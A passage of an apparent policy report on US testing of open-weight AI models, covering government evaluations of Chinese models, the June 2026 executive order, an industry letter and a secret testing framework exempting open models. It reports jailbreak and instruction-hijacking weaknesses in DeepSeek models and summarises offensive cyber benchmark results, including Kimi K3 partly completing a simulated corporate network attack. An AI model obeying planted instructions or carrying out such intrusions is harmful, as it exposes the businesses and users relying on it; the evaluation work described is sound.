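| GLM-5.2 | July 2026, 31 days after release | Similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026, four days before the date set for its weights | 32% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on software flaws |

CAISI tested one American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, as a comparison for Kimi K2 Thinking. On CVE-Bench, gpt-oss scored 42.2%.

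CAISI's figures put GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about level with GPT-5.2 overall and with Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber capabilities. The cyber figure agrees with the UK institute's estimate and leaves little of the "runway" that NTIA had counted on.

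CAISI found DeepSeek's models much easier to jailbreak than American ones, and easier to "hijack", which means taking control of a model by planting instructions in material it reads. Both weaknesses matter to a business, such as a bank, that builds a product on DeepSeek. They matter less for deliberate misuse because, as CAISI acknowledged in its report on GLM-5.2, people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

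### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights came out

The evaluation of Kimi K3 is the closest the government has come to publishing a timely test of a leading open-weight model. Moonshot AI launched K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released preliminary findings on 23 July.

ExploitBench has 41 tasks, each built on a real flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

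The two institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the most capable American models to between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way in. The simulation had no defenders, so a real network would be harder to attack.

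K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, but the results probably still understate what people could do with the weights. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they did not report fine-tuning K3 to bring out more of its hacking ability.

The test also could not have stopped Moonshot from releasing K3, because the American government had no say in the Chinese company's decision. The findings gave defenders four days' notice. By September, Simon Hedlin was listing K3 among the capable open-weight models that anyone can download.

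### What followed from the evaluations

In response to the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that relying on such models was "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

The administration considered stronger measures, according to Axios. One was an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The others were an official advisory against using the models and use of the Entity List, which cuts foreign companies off from American technology unless the supplier has a licence. In August 2026 Axios still described the policy on Chinese open models as far from resolved.

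Supporters of American open models have made more use of the findings. The Manhattan Institute cited the DeepSeek results to argue that American labs should publish more weights, and Hedlin cited the GLM-5.2 report when he warned that China might spread more dangerous models around the world. Both uses are fair, but CAISI meant its numbers to inform decisions about risk, and the clearest lesson people have drawn from them so far is commercial.

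### The June 2026 order

CAISI works with American developers by agreement. In May 2026 it announced deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A spokesperson said the government had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the AI Action Plan. The groups that praised the plan's testing measures had reason to be pleased, but the five companies did not include Meta or Nvidia, two large American publishers of open weights.

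Trump was due to sign an order on AI testing on 21 May, but he cancelled the event because he disliked parts of the text. PBS News quoted him as saying that America was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that lead. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, the rejected draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14 days.

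He signed the final version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. This is the official text, and everyone can read it. It has three main provisions on testing:

- **A classified threshold.** Agencies must develop secret benchmarks of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
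- **Voluntary access.** Developers can ask whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together.
- **No licensing.** Nothing in the section on testing authorizes a mandatory licence or approval for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models.

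The order does not mention open weights. On its face it applies to them, because it covers all "AI models" and a developer can give the government 30 days with a model before posting it online as easily as before selling access to it. The licensing clause protects publication, including the release of open weights, but it also rules out compulsory approval for closed models.

The order's threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help design a pathogen would not qualify. Biology is the field where CAIS and others were most worried about published weights. CAISI also lost the leading role the plan had given it in evaluating frontier models for national-security risks. The order leaves the threshold to the NSA and has other agencies consult the Commerce Department through NIST. CAISI's own agreements with companies could still cover biological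 risks.

Other parts of the order should help against misuse of any model, open or closed. Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and distributes fixes, and told the Department of Homeland Security to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get defensive tools. Small defenders like these gain least from restricted early access to closed models.

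### The industry letter of 24 July

While agencies were working out the framework, companies that build, sell or use open models published their case in a letter. Nvidia's copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July and lists 25 signatories. The total later passed 50. The original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face, the security company CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. The French company Mistral also signed, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not.

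The signatories argued that America's position will depend less on any single frontier model than on how widely AI spreads through factories, hospitals, farms and schools. They thought open weights help by lowering prices and keeping customers from being locked into one supplier. On safety, they thought a few closed models would be "single points of failure".

They asked the government to provide more computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique, and wanted narrow legal remedies when someone uses it unlawfully.

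The companies that signed the letter acknowledged the main risk of open weights, which is that developers cannot control them after release and "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". MIRI had said much the same in 2024. Unlike MIRI, the companies concluded that the government should not prohibit open weights and that any protections should be tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

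This is hard to reconcile with what the signatories had just conceded, because a rule that takes effect only after harm is demonstrated will always come too late for a model that nobody can recall. The letter's strongest points, on price and control, are about the ordinary models that businesses use. Voluntary testing of the few most capable models would burden the signatories very little, but they did not say whether they would accept it.

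### What reporters learned about the August framework

On 4 August, eleven days after the letter, White House staff went over the finished framework with AI companies. Very little official information about it is available. A White House official told Semafor that the government had completed it by the 1 August deadline. The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*. All other details come from people who spoke to reporters, mostly anonymously.

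Three news reports agree that the framework exempts open models from government review. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people who said the same. Axios reported that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source. The reports may share some sources, but their agreement is good evidence that officials described the framework this way.

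If open-weight models are exempt from federal testing, the exemption comes from the framework, not the order. Trump left the NSA to set a capability threshold, and his staff seem to have added a condition about how the developer releases the model.

Several details would have been a poor fit for open weights. During the 30 days, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log who did. These precautions are meant to keep a model secret, so most of the effort would be wasted if the developer planned to post the weights the next month. They would still be of some use, since a leak would take that month away from defenders.

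The tests are voluntary, though perhaps not entirely so in practice. Executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if a safety problem came up later, and OpenAI had delayed its newest models while the administration finished the framework. Fortune noted that being exempt could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, but also that some companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

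### Reasons for the exemption

The White House has not published its reasons along with the framework, so the explanations come from reporters and outside observers.

The simplest explanation for exempting open models is that they are less capable. Dahlkamp and colleagues wrote that open models did not yet match the top American models, and a framework for the state of the art would barely apply to them. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested another explanation, that the administration may have wanted more American open models after the summer's alarm about Chinese ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

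Lobbying may also have influenced the policy. Mark MacCarthy gave part of the credit to a campaign by Nvidia and smaller technology companies. Mitchell reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Bessent the week before the briefing. This shows that Huang had access, but not what he asked for. Both the lobbying and the policy were also consistent with the 2025 plan, so the administration may have needed little persuading.

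### The argument over the exemption

Chan and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, criticized the exemption for its effect on competition with China. Venkatasubramanian told Axios that it could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost", presumably because closed American models now face a review of up to a month and Chinese open models do not. But reviewing American open models too would not slow the Chinese ones, and it would leave American open developers worse off against them. Their criticism is therefore a better argument for a policy on Chinese models than for ending the exemption.

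Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the consultancy Monument Advocacy, defended the framework's scope. He called it a "pre-release cooperation mechanism", which depends on developers wanting good relations with Washington, and said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Limits on the use of Chinese models would have to come through rules on access and government purchasing. He is right about Moonshot and Alibaba, which develop Kimi and Qwen, but his point does not explain why Nvidia or Meta should be exempt, since they have as much reason to cooperate as OpenAI does.

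For those companies, a defender has to rely on NTIA's "runway", the lag between closed and open models. If the best open model is several months behind, the government has already tested a closed model with similar abilities, knows roughly what to expect, and can spend its limited time on the frontier. That is a decent reason to test open models less thoroughly, but not to skip them, because similar benchmark scores don't show what a model can do after fine-tuning. The lag can also disappear on particular skills, as it did that same month when GLM-5.3 came out.

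The exemption is also odd because testing before release matters most for open models. A government with only enough staff to test some models would have good reason to prioritize open ones, provided they were anywhere close to dangerous.

### Reports that open models could be added

At the 4 August briefing, officials told companies that they were already considering adding open models to the testing, according to Mitchell. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of the American coverage by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, added that exempt models might face review later if their capabilities jumped. Nine days after the briefing, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in the Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

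That appears to be the latest public information as of early December 2026. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials have made the change, dropped it, or are waiting for a model that qualifies.

The reported trigger, "frontier-level", has its own flaw, because the frontier keeps moving. Suppose an American open model in early 2027 matches the capabilities of a closed model that the government insisted on seeing in the summer of 2026. If closed models have improved since then, the open model would no longer be at the frontier and would still be exempt, even though it is as dangerous as the model that worried officials. A fixed threshold, which Trump's order seems to call for, would cover it.

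Other federal documents from late summer and autumn offer little evidence of whether testing covered open-weight models. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, reported that the White House's new strategy for national-security technology names 15 critical areas and never mentions open weights. A year earlier, the White House had written of their "geostrategic value". But the strategy's lists are explicitly incomplete, and the White House science office still had to produce a separate plan for AI.

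By November, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. This matters particularly for open models because the White House has committed to promoting American ones, and a tester that answers to it may be reluctant to announce that one of them is too dangerous to publish.

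### How the organizations answered

FLI responded the day after Trump signed the order. In *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), Anthony Aguirre called it "an important step in the right direction" but said that voluntary frameworks were not enough. He wanted the most powerful systems to undergo mandatory government review before deployment, and the government to have the power to block any that posed an unacceptable risk to national security.

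Aguirre did not mention open-weight models, which had no exemption in June for him to object to. His proposal would still cover them, because an agency that can block a model's release could stop its weights from being offered for download. The proposal is consistent with FLI's March 2025 request for controls with no exception for open-source models, but is broader in that it would apply to domestic releases without relying on export law.

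The Alliance for Secure AI had been fairly happy with the 2025 plan, but its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, objected, as FLI did, that the later order was voluntary. He said in a statement quoted by California Insider that AI companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily". The IST expert was also disappointed and called the order a missed opportunity.

A wider group criticized the framework's secrecy. Mitchell quoted Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who accepted that the government might need to classify its benchmarks but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the text. ARI also attacked the secrecy and, as in 2025, did not mention open weights. CAIS did mention them, but in reply to the industry letter. None of these statements reversed a group's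 earlier position on open models, though CAIS had become blunter.

Some newer proposals would tie testing to release in a way the framework does not. In October the Manhattan Institute suggested giving the leading laboratories the antitrust protection they want so that they can work together against theft and distillation. In return, they would publish open-weight versions of their models on a regular schedule, each after it passed an independent risk evaluation. Hedlin wanted the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models met set performance and safety standards, and to pay only on delivery.

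Hedlin's scheme resembles the Institute for Progress's prizes on a much larger scale, and neither would stop a developer from publishing a model that failed. The Manhattan Institute's version is somewhat stronger because the laboratories it has in mind mostly keep their weights private now, so a model that failed its evaluation would stay closed.
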